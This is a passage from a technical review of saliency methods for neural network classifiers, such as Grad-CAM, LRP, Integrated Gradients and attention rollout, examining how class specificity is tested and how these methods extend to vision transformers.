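Selvaraju and colleagues proposed a combined method, Guided Grad-CAM, to get both class specificity and detail. It enlarges the Grad-CAM map to the size of the image and multiplies it, pixel by pixel, by the Guided Backpropagation map:

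$$G^c(p) = \mathrm{enlarge}(L^c)(p) \times B^c(p)$$

Here $L^c$ is the Grad-CAM map for class $c$ and $B^c$ is the Guided Backpropagation map. For "tiger cat", the result shows the cat's stripes, ears and eyes but not the dog. Selvaraju and colleagues interpret the stripes as important for predicting this kind of cat.

The method gives little support for that interpretation, because $B^c$ hardly depends on the class. Suppose Guided Backpropagation gives a stripe 0.8 and the plain fur beside it 0.2 for both classes. If Grad-CAM gives this part of the cat 1 for "tiger cat" and 0.1 for "boxer", the products are 0.8 and 0.2 for "tiger cat" and 0.08 and 0.02 for "boxer". The stripe is four times as bright as the fur in both maps. The class therefore determines which animal is visible but hardly affects the pattern on it.

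*There and Back Again* compared maps for the classes that VGG-16 ranked most and least likely in 1,000 ImageNet photographs. With Guided Backpropagation, the map barely changed between the two classes, and the correlation was close to 1 at every layer tested. This may help explain a masking test in *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, where Guided Grad-CAM did well for the true class but worse than CLRP for the second most probable class.

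### Comparing methods at the same layer

Grad-CAM has a tick for "Class specific" and Integrated Gradients does not, but this could be due to the layer each method is usually applied to rather than the method itself. Integrated Gradients usually traces the score through every layer back to the input image, while Grad-CAM usually starts from feature maps that already respond to parts of objects and explains only the few layers after them.

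To separate the two, Rao and colleagues applied each method at several depths, treating the lower layers as fixed preprocessing and their feature maps as the "image" to be explained. Each test image was a 2×2 grid of photographs from four different classes, and the network had classified each photograph with at least 99% confidence. The score is the share of the map's positive values that fall inside the target class's quarter, so a uniform map scores 0.25. They computed 2,000 maps per method on VGG-11 and ResNet-18.

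At the input pixels, positive scores from Integrated Gradients and gradient times input were almost as likely to fall outside the target's quarter as inside it. Grad-CAM did even worse. On VGG-11, its median score was below that of a uniform map, and it highlighted edges in all four photographs. At the last convolutional layer, all three methods located the target about equally well. The journal version reports the same trend in seven networks. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input improved steadily with depth, while Grad-CAM was poor until close to the last layer.

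The 2020 table thus compares Grad-CAM at its best layer with Integrated Gradients at its worst layer. When both are computed at the same layer, there is little reason to give them different entries under "Class specific".

The methods agree partly because some of them are mathematically equivalent. Gradient times input, applied to feature maps instead of pixels, is the same calculation as HiResCAM, and HiResCAM equals Grad-CAM on a ResNet's last layer. The results for VGG networks are therefore better evidence. The layer is also only part of the explanation, because the plain gradient has the same value in every cell of a ResNet's last feature map, so a method must also use the activations to locate anything there.

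#### The best layer for each method

*There and Back Again* reports a similar comparison using the pointing game, which counts a hit if the brightest point of a map lies on or within 15 pixels of an object of the target class. The table shows each method's results at its best layer for difficult photographs from Pascal VOC 2007, where the target covers less than a quarter of the image and another class is also present.

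| Method | ResNet-50, best layer | Hits | VGG-16, best layer | Hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Last stage | 82.3% | Last convolutional layer | 74.0% |
| Gradient times input | Last stage | 81.9% | Last convolutional layer | 74.5% |
| Plain gradient | Second of four stages | 70.3% | End of the fourth of five blocks | 66.4% |
| Guided Backpropagation | Third stage | 67.9% | Input | 53.0% |

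Always pointing at the centre of the image would score 42.4%, and Grad-CAM on ResNet-50 scored lower than this at most of the earlier layers. Grad-CAM averages the gradient across locations, so any difference between locations in its map must come from the activations. The researchers measured the class information in each layer's activations by training a simple classifier on them, and its accuracy generally rose with depth. In shallow layers, the same feature maps respond to both dogs and cats, and averaged gradients cannot distinguish the two.

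Gradient times input improved when the researchers multiplied its maps from all depths, giving more weight to layers whose activations predicted the class better. Its score rose from 81.9% to 83.8% on ResNet-50 and from 74.5% to 77.4% on VGG-16. These gains may be slightly overstated, because they come from the best of eight ways of combining the maps.

#### Class information hidden in pixel maps

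Integrated Gradients maps contain class information at the pixel level, though it is hard to see. Rao and colleagues blurred the maps with a Gaussian filter, which averages away speckle. On VGG-11, the blurred maps scored higher than Grad-CAM at the last layer, even though they explain the whole network. The two methods also began to succeed and fail on the same images. With a blur standard deviation of about 32 pixels, the rank correlation between their scores rose from 0.34 to 0.80 on VGG-11 and from 0.18 to 0.63 on ResNet-18.

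The blur is as wide as one cell of a ResNet's last feature map, so the blurred map loses most of the detail that made Integrated Gradients count as an input-domain method. Whether blurring helps also depends on the architecture. Blurring gradient times input helped on VGG-11 without batch normalization, but not on VGG-11 with batch normalization or on ResNet-18.

LRP seems to avoid this trade-off. In the journal version, Rao and colleagues used the epsilon rule in the fully connected layers, the z+ rule in the convolutional layers and the bounded rule at the pixels. This combination located the target well at every depth and did best overall. When they replaced the z+ rule with the gamma rule and set $\gamma$ to 0.01 or below, which keeps nearly the full weight of negative contributions, the pixel maps located the target poorly.

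Their explanation is that the z+ rule preserves the sign of the relevance as it passes back to the input. If the last layer has positive relevance on the target and negative relevance elsewhere, the pixel scores follow the same pattern. The map then has a score for every pixel, but its ability to find the right object comes from the last layer, much as in Grad-CAM. This fits Sixt and colleagues' finding that on VGG-16 the class can change whole regions of a composite LRP map but not the detail inside them. It fits less well with their result for ResNet-50, where even the regions converged. Image size may partly explain the difference, because Rao and colleagues used images of 448 by 448 pixels, which give a ResNet's last stage 14 by 14 cells instead of 7 by 7.

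## How is class specificity tested, and what do the tests show?

"Class specific" can mean at least three things. In a photograph of a dog and a cat, it can mean that the map for "cat" differs from the map for "dog", that the map for "cat" falls on the cat, or that covering the pixels it marks lowers the network's score for "cat". Each can be true without the others. If the map moves from the dog to the lawn when the user asks about the cat, it has changed with the class but doesn't locate the cat. A map that marks the cat's tail is in the right place, but covering the tail may not lower the score if the network recognises cats by their ears.

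Researchers test the three claims in different ways, and a method that ignores the class completely can do well in several of these tests.

| Claim | Test | Can a map that ignores the class do well? |
|---|---|---|
| The map changes with the class | Compare the maps for two classes | No, but random noise can |
| The map lands on the class's object | Use photographs with one object | Yes |
| The map lands on the class's object | Use pictures with several objects | No |
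| The marked pixels affect the class | Cover them and track the true class | Yes |
| The marked pixels affect the class | Cover them and track a less likely class | Rarely |

### Comparing the maps for two classes

The random logit test by Sixt and colleagues compares the map for a photograph's true class with the map for a random class, using structural similarity (SSIM), where 1 means identical. Methods whose relevance converges, such as LRP with the z+ rule, scored very close to 1. The other methods scored between 0.4 and 0.8.

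A score near 1 is a clear failure, but a lower score is harder to interpret. The random class is usually not in the picture, and nobody knows what the map for "aircraft carrier" should look like on a photograph of a dog. Noise also lowers the similarity of two maps. In *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), a benchmark on remote-sensing images, a random baseline averaged 0.97 on a metric called RL, which is probably this test, and scored higher than every real method. The test can therefore expose a method that ignores the class, but passing it doesn't show that a map contains evidence about the class.

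The result also depends on which two classes are compared. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation metrics, lists studies that compare the most likely class with either the least likely class or a random one. It classifies these tests under plausibility, because maps that differ between classes help people understand the reason for each label. That seems too narrow, because if a network uses different evidence for two classes and the map stays the same, the map misrepresents the network, even if it is easy to understand.

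Williamson and colleagues compared maps for a harder pair of classes, the two to which the network gives the highest probability. They took the brightest 5% of pixels in each map and measured how many the two maps share. A method passes if a statistical test shows that the median overlap is below 50%. This limit is lenient, since two random maps would share about 5% of these pixels.

On ImageNet photographs, Grad-CAM passed on DenseNet-201 but failed on VGG-19, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt. Gur and colleagues also used VGG-19 but gave Grad-CAM a tick in their table. The results may differ because their figure shows two different animals, while most ImageNet photographs show one main object. In those photographs, the two most likely classes are often two names for the same object, such as two breeds of dog, and the network may have used the same region for both. Grad-CAM can therefore draw nearly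 the same map for two similar breeds even if it can separate a dog from a cat.

The DenseNet result depends on the layer. When Williamson and colleagues moved from the last convolutional layer to the normalisation layer after it, Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, LayerCAM and Ablation-CAM went from clear passes to clear failures. They explain that, on average, fewer than 20 channels per class are active in the convolutional layer, and that these channels are highly selective. However, that layer produces only 32 channels, while the classifier receives 1,920, most of them from earlier layers. Maps from the convolutional layer therefore leave out most of the evidence the classifier uses, so the failures at the normalisation layer are probably the better guide to how Grad-CAM behaves on this network.

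Passing the overlap test is also weak evidence that the marked pixels affect the network's prediction. Williamson and colleagues covered the 5% of pixels that each method marked brightest and measured the drop in the network's confidence in the true class. On VGG-19, the drops were smallest for the two methods that passed the overlap test.

| Method, on VGG-19 | Overlap test | Drop in confidence |
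|---|---|---|
| LayerCAM | Fails | 0.154 |
| Score-CAM | Fails | 0.147 |
| Ablation-CAM | Fails | 0.135 |
| Grad-CAM | Fails | 0.133 |
| CASE | Passes | 0.132 |
| Grad-CAM++ | Passes | 0.102 |

The differences between CASE, Grad-CAM and Ablation-CAM are too small to mean much, but LayerCAM and Score-CAM clearly perform better than CASE, which leaves out influential features that several classes share.

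#### Birds made of known parts

Artificial images let researchers specify how a map should change. *ConEx* (2026), which proposes a concept-based saliency method, uses a test from FunnyBirds, a dataset of computer-generated birds. Each class of bird has its own combination of parts. For each image, the test picks two classes that each share two parts with the bird shown, and the two pairs don't overlap. For example, the bird might have the beak and wings of class 1 and the tail and feet of class 2.

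The method then produces a map for each class. It scores half a point if the beak and wings receive more importance in the map for class 1 than in the map for class 2, and another half if the tail and feet receive more in the map for class 2. A method that produces the same map for both classes scores zero, because the importances are equal. Random maps score half a point on average, so they no longer get the highest score.

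This is a better test than the random logit test because it checks the direction of the change, but it doesn't check the size. A difference in the sixth decimal place is enough for a full score, so LRP with the z+ rule might score well on a remainder too small to see in the picture. Using this test with a similarity measure would cover both direction and size.

### Finding the right object

Many benchmarks test saliency maps only for the class the network predicted. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), for example, compares 13 methods on 8 networks, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs with object outlines. It scores faithfulness, localization, robustness and complexity, but always for the predicted class, so a map that ignores the class can still score well on photographs with one main object.

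The pointing game, which checks only whether a map's brightest pixel lies inside a box around the object, has the same problem with such photographs. Gu and colleagues found that always pointing at the centre of the image does surprisingly well on ImageNet, so they made the game harder. They kept the brightest pixels that together held a chosen percentage of the map's total, and counted a hit only if all of them lay inside the box. Both versions of CLRP did much better than LRP at every percentage. But on VGG-16, Guided Backpropagation, whose maps hardly depend on the class, beat CLRP at some settings. The harder game mostly rewards maps without stray pixels in the background.

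*Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* uses a similar version, which keeps a chosen percentage of the map's positive pixels. Guided Grad-CAM was more accurate when less than 67% were kept, and SGLRP was more accurate from 67% up. The paper's formula counts hits pixel by pixel, so random pixels should score about 50%. In the ImageNet test by Kohlbrenner and colleagues, a uniform map had 54.7% of its relevance inside the box. But the paper's random baseline scored close to zero, which suggests that one pixel outside the box was enough for a miss, as in the game by Gu and colleagues. If so, SGLRP's lead would come largely from its subtraction, which sets many background pixels to zero.

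Coarse maps have an unfair advantage in some versions of the pointing game. *Playing the network backward* (2026) examines the version in Quantus, a software package for evaluating explanations, which counts a hit if any pixel tied for the highest score lies on the object. Maps made of large uniform patches can have hundreds or thousands of tied pixels, while a pixel-level map usually has a single highest pixel. Picking one of the tied pixels at random removed most of the advantage of LIME and KernelSHAP, two methods that score whole patches. After all maps were averaged over the same 16-by-16-pixel cells, the leading methods' scores were closer together, and Grad-CAM, LayerCAM and LRP with the gamma rule led on ResNet-50.

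#### Grids of photographs

A method that draws the same map for every class cannot score well on a grid of photographs from different classes. In a grid of four, the cells' shares of the map's positive values add up to 1, so the method's average score is exactly 0.25, however well it outlines the objects. A method can score higher only if its map changes with the class and shifts towards the photograph of that class.

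A low score doesn't always mean the map is wrong. The network takes the whole grid as input, so a photograph can affect the score of a class shown elsewhere. Rao and colleagues give an example with two dogs of different breeds in opposite corners. The features of the second dog influenced the logit for the first, so a map that highlighted both dogs might have been correct. They therefore also tested networks with disconnected cells. The grid is still the strongest of these tests of whether a map finds the right object, provided the classes look different enough.

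#### Segmentation scores

Gur and colleagues also compared each map with hand-drawn outlines. For ImageNet, they explained the top predicted class. For Pascal VOC, whose photographs can show several classes, they trained a multi-label network and explained every label with a probability above 0.5. Pixel accuracy is the share of pixels the map correctly marks as object or background. Average precision normally measures how well the scores rank object pixels above background pixels, without relying on a single cutoff.

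| Method | Cutoff | ImageNet, pixel accuracy | ImageNet, average precision | VOC, pixel accuracy | VOC, average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | Mean | 72.7 | 67.4 | 70.1 | 34.9 |
| SmoothGrad | Mean | 70.1 | 65.1 | 69.9 | 34.3 |
| LRP (z+ rule) | Mean | 74.9 | 69.9 | 66.6 | 40.8 |
| LRP-αβ | Zero | 29.6 | 47.5 | 70.8 | 37.0 |
| FullGrad | Mean | 75.8 | 70.6 | 26.9 | 19.7 |
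| Grad-CAM | Mean | 66.5 | 62.4 | 52.6 | 41.7 |
| RAP | Zero | 78.8 | 73.7 | 72.8 | 39.6 |
| CLRP | Zero | 53.3 | 54.6 | 72.8 | 37.9 |
| SGLRP | Zero | 54.5 | 55.1 | 73.1 | 32.6 |
| AGF | Zero | 79.9 | 76.7 | 77.5 | 45.9 |

AGF has the best score in every column, but the ImageNet columns barely measure class specificity. Grad-CAM, CLRP and SGLRP are marked as class-specific, yet they score lower than Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, LRP, FullGrad and RAP, which are not.

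Gur and colleagues also used different cutoffs for different methods. For maps with positive and negative values, they treated every positive pixel as part of the object. For maps with only positive values, they used the map's mean as the cutoff. Suppose two object pixels score 8 and 6 and three background pixels score 0.1 each. A cutoff of zero marks all five pixels as object, while the mean, 2.86, marks only the two object pixels. A cutoff of zero suits RAP and AGF, whose subtraction step pushes weak pixels below zero. CLRP and SGLRP have no such step, so every faint positive pixel in the background counts as an error. Their average precision on ImageNet is also low, so the cutoff doesn't fully explain their poor results.

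The effect of computing Grad-CAM at a different layer depends on the metric. When Gur and colleagues computed it four layers earlier, its pixel accuracy on VOC fell from 52.6 to 18.4, but its average precision rose from 41.7 to 44.5, close to AGF's 45.9.

### Covering the brightest patch

Removal tests check whether the marked pixels influence the class. Gu and colleagues found the brightest pixel in the map for the true class, replaced a 9-by-9-pixel patch there with average colours, and measured how far the true class's score fell.

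| Patch chosen by | Drop on VGG-16 | Drop on AlexNet |
|---|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.4480 | 0.1843 |
| CLRP2 | 0.3913 | 0.2030 |
| CLRP1 | 0.3844 | 0.2093 |
| Plain gradient | 0.3760 | 0.1716 |
| LRP | 0.3713 | 0.1624 |
| Chance | 0.0809 | 0.0766 |

Gu and colleagues conclude that CLRP's explanations are more discriminative than LRP's. The difference is substantial on AlexNet but small on VGG-16, where Guided Backpropagation performs clearly best although its maps barely depend on the class.

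Guided Backpropagation can win this test because a map doesn't have to be class-specific to do well. Its brightest pixel usually lies on a sharp detail of the main object, such as an eye, and covering this detail lowers the score of every class that relies on it. In a photograph with one object, those classes include the true one. CLRP avoids details that the true class shares with other classes, even if covering them would lower the score more. Gu and colleagues also acknowledge that the test uses only one pixel of the map.

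They ran a much better version of the test on the eight hidden units they had explained with CLRP2. They covered the most important patch for each unit and measured the change in all eight. The unit whose patch was covered usually dropped the most, which shows that the patch matters more to that unit than to the others. The test on the true class cannot show this. The exception was a pair of units that shared a patch, since both of their maps highlighted the same tiger. The same design would work for classes, by covering the patch for "cat" and checking that the "cat" score falls more than the "dog" score.

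#### The second most probable class

Iwana and colleagues noted that a saliency method may do well on a test of the true class just by finding the most conspicuous object. They therefore repeated the test for the class with the second highest probability, using VGG-16, 50,000 photographs and patches 1 to 9 pixels wide.

At every patch size, covering the patches chosen by SGLRP lowered the probability of the true class more than covering those chosen by LRP or CLRP. Guided Grad-CAM did slightly better than SGLRP for patches of 5 pixels or more. For the second class, SGLRP did best at every size, and Guided Grad-CAM did worse than CLRP. Covering the patches chosen by LRP raised the probability of the second class, as did covering random patches.

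Such a rise is possible because each class's probability depends on all the logits. For example, if the top two classes have logits of 5 and 4 and the other classes have negligible probability, the second class has a probability of 0.27.

| Effect of covering the patch | New logits | Probability of the second class |
|---|---|---|
| Lowers only the first class | 4 and 4 | 0.50 |
| Lowers both classes equally | 4 and 3 | 0.27 |
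| Lowers only the second class | 5 and 3 | 0.12 |

LRP's patch probably lay on the object of the top class, so covering it helped the second class. A method does well only if it finds pixels that matter more to the second class than to the other classes.

Guided Grad-CAM does poorly at this because it multiplies a coarse map that depends on the class by a detailed map that barely depends on it. Suppose that in the map for "spider", Grad-CAM gives the spider 1 and the web around it 0.5, while Guided Backpropagation gives the spider 0.3 and the sharper threads of the web 0.9. The products are 0.3 for the spider and 0.45 for the web, so the brightest pixel lies on the web. Iwana and colleagues conclude that Guided Grad-CAM is largely limited to the most salient class. This slightly overstates the result, because the test uses only the brightest pixel, and the rest of the map may still shift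 towards the spider.

The test favours SGLRP, which starts from the gradient of the same probability that the test measures. Measuring the logit instead would favour it less. But CLRP, which doesn't use the probability, also beat Guided Grad-CAM, so the metric alone doesn't explain the advantage of contrastive methods.

### Deleting the least relevant pixels first

The negative perturbation test by Gur and colleagues deletes pixels from the lowest score to the highest and tracks the accuracy of VGG-19 on the ImageNet validation photographs. If the map is good, the pixels most important to the classification are deleted last, so accuracy stays high for longer. The test result is the area under the accuracy curve.

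The first run of the test used maps for the predicted class, and the second used maps for the target class, which here means the true label. When the network classifies a photograph correctly, the two classes are the same, and so are the two maps. All of the difference between the runs therefore comes from misclassified photographs.

Gur and colleagues wrote their code in PyTorch, a software library that lists an accuracy of 72.376% for its VGG-19. They say only that their network was pre-trained, but if it had this accuracy, it misclassified about 27.6% of the photographs. Dividing the difference between the runs by 0.276 then gives the average difference for a misclassified photograph.

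| Method | Predicted class | Target class | Difference | Difference on misclassified photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 10.4 | 10.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| SmoothGrad | 12.0 | 12.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| LRP (z+ rule) | 26.8 | 26.8 | 0 | 0 |
| LRP-αβ | 18.8 | 18.8 | 0 | 0 |
| FullGrad | 32.1 | 32.4 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| Grad-CAM | 37.8 | 39.4 | 1.6 | 5.8 |
| RAP | 38.7 | 38.7 | 0 | 0 |
| CLRP | 29.8 | 31.6 | 1.8 | 6.5 |
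| SGLRP | 29.9 | 32.4 | 2.5 | 9.1 |
| AGF | 38.9 | 40.0 | 1.1 | 4.0 |

The published scores are rounded to one decimal place, which can change a value in the last column by almost 0.4. The values for Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad could therefore be anywhere from about 0 to 0.7.

Both runs seem to count an answer as correct only if it matches the true label, since LRP, LRP-αβ and RAP would otherwise be unlikely to have identical scores in both. If so, accuracy on a misclassified photograph starts at zero and can rise only if deleting pixels changes the network's answer to the right one. Grad-CAM's value of 5.8 means roughly that the network gives the right answer for 5.8 percentage points more of the deletion process when the pixels kept are those marked for the true class rather than those marked for the class it wrongly predicted.

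The four methods with ticks in the table's class-specificity row have the four largest differences, and no method without a tick has a difference above 0.3 before rescaling. The scores themselves do not match the ticks, since RAP reaches 38.7 for the target class, far above CLRP and SGLRP, even though its map is the same for both classes. Nearly three quarters of the photographs are correctly classified, and for those a map scores well mostly by keeping the main object in one piece. The network's errors are often between two similar animals, so a map that covers the animal suits both labels.

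AGF has the highest score in both runs, but the smallest difference between them of the four methods with ticks. Gur and colleagues present the test as evidence that AGF explains individual classes well. It shows that AGF keeps the useful pixels, but SGLRP's maps depend more on the class. However, SGLRP's maps preserve much less accuracy overall, so a large difference alone doesn't show that a method explains classes well either.

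Grad-CAM's results also depend on the layer. When Gur and colleagues moved it four layers earlier, its scores in the two runs fell to 29.9 and 30.9, and at eight layers earlier they were 16.0 and 16.5. The difference between the runs shrank from 1.6 to 1.0 and then to 0.5, which is consistent with the comparisons of methods at the same layer.

### The disagreement over Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad

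Gur and colleagues leave the class-specificity cells in their table blank for Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. Sixt and colleagues list both among the methods that do not converge, because both methods average true gradients. The maps from these two methods should therefore change with the class. Both judgements can be right, because they concern different claims and probably different versions of the methods.

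The first difference is the sign. Integrated Gradients produces positive and negative scores, but Gur and colleagues list it and SmoothGrad among the methods that give only positive values, so they must have removed the sign. This can erase the difference between classes. Suppose two regions score (4, −4) for "dog" and (−4, 4) for "cat". The two maps are opposites, but their absolute values are both (4, 4). The blank cells may therefore describe how people commonly draw these maps rather than the scores the methods compute. Removing the sign is reasonable for SmoothGrad, since its inventors recommended absolute values for photographs.

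The perturbation test is also weak evidence for the blank cells. Scores of 10 to 12 mean that accuracy collapsed early in both runs, so the two scores could hardly differ. Pixel-level gradient maps are speckled, so deleting the lowest-scoring pixels removes parts of the object all over, and the network soon fails whichever class the map explains. LRP's identical scores are more convincing, because LRP preserved more accuracy and a proof explains why its maps converge.

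The grid tests by Rao and colleagues are stronger evidence, because Integrated Gradients at the input pixels hardly located the right photograph until blurring the maps brought out the class information. The blank cell is a fair warning for someone looking at an ordinary, unblurred map, but it is wrong if it means that the scores don't depend on the class.

A different baseline might change the result again. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (Kavak and Wachinger, 2026) tested whether Integrated Gradients benefits from curved paths drawn by image generators, which several recent methods use instead of the straight line from a black image. It compared 15 methods on three datasets and two classifiers, using nine metrics for faithfulness, localization and class sensitivity. The curves did not help, since straightening the generated paths while keeping their end points gave equally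 good or better maps.

Replacing the black baseline with random noise helped. Averaging the maps from several noise images ranked first on seven of the nine metrics and second on the other two. This is still Integrated Gradients, with the same formula and straight path. A result for the black baseline, which most older comparisons used, therefore doesn't establish how well the method separates classes in general.

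## Do these properties carry over to transformers?

Gur and colleagues made their table for convolutional networks such as VGG-19, but many newer image classifiers and most language models are transformers. A vision transformer cuts the photograph into patches, typically of 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. With patches of that size, a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 tokens. The network adds a class token and computes the logits from it at the end. In a language model, each token stands for a word or a piece of a word.

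Tokens exchange information in attention layers. For each token, the layer takes a weighted average of "values", which are numbers computed from all the tokens. The weights come from a softmax over comparisons between tokens, so they add up to 1 and, like the values, depend on the image. A convolution multiplies activations by the same weights for every image. Transformers also contain normalization layers, which divide each token by its own standard deviation, and activation functions such as GELU, whose output can be negative.

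Negative activations are a problem for the z+ rule, which Montavon and colleagues derived for inputs that cannot be negative. Programs often implement the rule by keeping only positive activations and positive weights. An activation of −2 with a weight of −3 contributes +6, but this version discards it. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, instead keep every positive product of activation and weight. Their method also handles skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. The two parts can nearly cancel, which makes their shares as unstable as under the basic LRP rule, so the method rescales the two parts' totals.

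### Gradients through normalization and attention

Gradient times input scores don't add up to the logit when the network has a normalization layer. They add up only if the logit rises in proportion to the image's brightness, and normalization cancels that rise. Suppose a simplified layer divides a token by its length, so that (3, 4) becomes (0.6, 0.8). Doubling the token doesn't change the output, and gradient times input gives scores of 0.384 and −0.384 for the first output, which add up to zero instead of 0.6. If the program treats the divisor of 5 as a constant, the scores are 0.6 and 0, which add up to the output again.

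Attention causes the opposite error. If an attention weight of 0.5 multiplies a value of 4, the product is 2, but gradient times input assigns 2 to the weight and another 2 to the value.

Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, extended LRP with rules for both operations. AttnLRP treats the divisor in a normalization layer as a constant. At a product, it gives half the relevance to each factor, so the weight and the value in this example get 1 each. The weight's share then passes back through the softmax:

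$$R_i = x_i \Big( R'_i - s_i \sum_j R'_j \Big)$$

Here $x_i$ is an input to the softmax, $s_i$ is the corresponding output, and $R'_i$ is that output's relevance. The rule is gradient times input for this step, and it does not conserve relevance. Achtibat and colleagues accept this because a softmax gives equal weights even when all its inputs are zero, so part of its output behaves like a bias.

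Conservative propagation, an LRP variant from 2022, treated the attention weights as constants and sent all the relevance to the value vectors. The resulting map can show which tokens supplied the information, but not which tokens made the network attend to them.

Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, proved that AttnLRP can run as a modified backward pass. To halve the relevance at a product, the program writes the product as two equal halves and blocks the gradient through one of them. This halves the gradient without changing the network's output. Multiplying the modified gradient by the activation gives the AttnLRP score. This implementation ran about 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the original software.

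Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024) arrived at similar rules in *LibraGrad* by trying to repair gradients. LibraGrad treats the divisors, the attention weights and the gate in GELU as constants. The gate is the number between 0 and 1 by which GELU multiplies its input $z$. With a constant gate, the backward factor becomes $f(z)/z$, the ratio that Ancona and colleagues used to describe LRP as a modified gradient.

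| Step | Gradient times input | Conservative propagation | AttnLRP | LibraGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divisor in normalization | Differentiated | Constant | Constant | Constant |
| Attention weight times value | Both count in full | Value only | Half each | Value only |
| Softmax | Differentiated | Skipped | Gradient times input | Skipped |

LibraGrad and conservative propagation are therefore identical in how they treat attention and normalization, although the 2020 table would list one under Gradients and the other under Attribution. For transformers, it is more informative to ask how a method alters the backward rule, as in the four-question classification, than to ask which family it belongs to.

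#### How much the corrections help

Mehri and colleagues covered the parts of the image that each map ranked highest and measured how quickly seven transformers failed, with a higher score meaning a better map. They applied their correction to FullGrad+, a version of FullGrad that also adds gradient times activation at every layer. The correction raised its average score from 40.6 to 64.2, compared with 44.9 for AttnLRP and 25.4 for random maps. On EVA2-S, one of the seven networks, the corrected method scored 71.7. Removing the correction for normalization lowered that score to 49.9, while removing the correction for attention lowered it only to 65.2, so normalization was the bigger problem on this network.

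AttnLRP's scores on images depend heavily on the rule used in the linear layers. Achtibat and colleagues measured the area between the curves for removing the least relevant parts first and the most relevant parts first. On the vision transformer ViT-B-16, conservative propagation scored 2.53 with the epsilon rule and 6.06 with the gamma rule. AttnLRP, also with the gamma rule, scored 6.19, so the new attention rules added very little for images. They helped more in explaining LLaMa 2's next-word predictions on Wikipedia text, where AttnLRP scored 10.93 and conservative propagation 7.85. Achtibat and colleagues call tuning $\gamma$ crucial for vision transformers, so a low AttnLRP score in another group's comparison may partly reflect that group's choice of $\gamma$.

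Researchers still disagree about whether to hold attention constant. *DAVE* (2026) does so, as *Playing the network backward* points out, while AttnLRP passes relevance through the softmax. *Revisiting LRP* criticises earlier LRP methods for transformers because they ignore the positional encoding, the part of the input that represents where each token is, and so lose the relevance that belongs to position.

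Some newer transformers restrict attention to local windows or merge patches from layer to layer. On these networks, according to *HiLRP* (2026), existing LRP methods for transformers either stop at an unsupported layer or lose relevance without warning. *HiLRP* compared 14 methods on 10 architectures and found no earlier method that was reliable on every family of vision transformers. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, AttnLRP could be applied to only one of seven transformers, and rankings from convolutional networks did not reliably carry over to transformers.

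### Bringing the class into attention maps

Attention weights look like a ready-made saliency map, since they show how much each token draws from the others. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020) introduced attention rollout, which combines the weights from all layers. For each layer, the method averages the weights over the attention heads (parallel copies of the attention calculation) and adds the identity matrix to represent the skip connection. It then multiplies the matrices of all $B$ layers:

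$$\text{rollout} = \hat{A}^{(1)} \hat{A}^{(2)} \cdots \hat{A}^{(B)}, \qquad \hat{A}^{(b)} = I + \text{mean over heads of } A^{(b)}$$

Rollout takes its map from the class token's row. Its formula has no class score, so the map is the same for "dog" and "cat". A blank cell for rollout under "Class specific" would follow from its definition, unlike LRP's blank cell.

Chefer and colleagues replaced the attention weights with a product of relevance and gradients:

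$$\bar{A}^{(b)} = I + \text{mean over heads of } \left( \nabla A^{(b)} \odot R^{(b)} \right)^+$$

$R^{(b)}$ is the relevance that reaches the attention weights of layer $b$, and $\nabla A^{(b)}$ is the gradient of the target's score with respect to those weights. The method keeps only the positive products of the two and then multiplies the results across layers, as in rollout.

Suppose a transformer has one layer with one head, and the class token gives a dog patch a weight of 0.5 and a cat patch 0.3. Rollout scores the patches 0.5 and 0.3 for both classes. If the patches' relevance is 0.4 and 0.3 for both classes, relevance alone doesn't distinguish the classes either. But if the gradients are 2 and −1 for "dog" and −1 and 2 for "cat", multiplying them by relevance and setting negative products to zero gives (0.8, 0) for "dog" and (0, 0.6) for "cat".

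Chefer and colleagues tested the method with a ViT-base network on the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs. They repeated the deletion test that Gur and colleagues used, masking between 10% and 90% of the pixels. They also ran it in reverse, masking the highest-scoring pixels first, in which case a lower test score is better.

| Method | Lowest first, predicted class | Lowest first, target class | Highest first, predicted class | Highest first, target class |
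|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chefer and colleagues | 54.16 | 55.04 | 17.03 | 16.04 |
| Rollout | 53.10 | same map | 20.05 | same map |
| Partial LRP | 50.49 | 50.49 | 19.64 | 19.64 |
| LRP | 43.49 | 43.49 | 41.94 | 41.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 41.52 | 42.02 | 34.06 | 33.56 |

Only Grad-CAM and the new method improved when they explained the true label instead of the prediction. As in the older version of this test, the improvement can come only from photographs that the network misclassified. Rollout scored 53.10 without using any class information, so the first column depends little on class specificity. Better evidence of class specificity is that the new method produced a different map for each class in photographs of two objects, but Chefer and colleagues show these maps only as pictures.

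Grad-CAM may score low partly because it fits the architecture poorly. Only the class token reaches the classifier, so the gradient at the network's final output is zero for every patch. Chefer and colleagues therefore applied Grad-CAM to the class token's row in the last attention layer.

A later version by the same group drops the relevance and multiplies the attention weights by their gradients. Both this version and plain rollout are still used. *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (2026) uses a gradient-weighted method to explain a class and rollout to show where attention goes in general. The paper's argument for rollout is that each photograph in its dataset contains one labelled bird. That is a reasonable argument for using rollout to check whether the network attends to the bird, but rollout cannot show why the network chose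 one species over another.

LibraGrad's corrected FullGrad+ also separated two animals in the same photograph, although the 2020 table leaves the class-specificity cell blank for the original FullGrad. This evidence also consists of pictures. *DAVE* reports scores only for the predicted class, so its results can't show whether the method is class-specific.

### When the class is the next word

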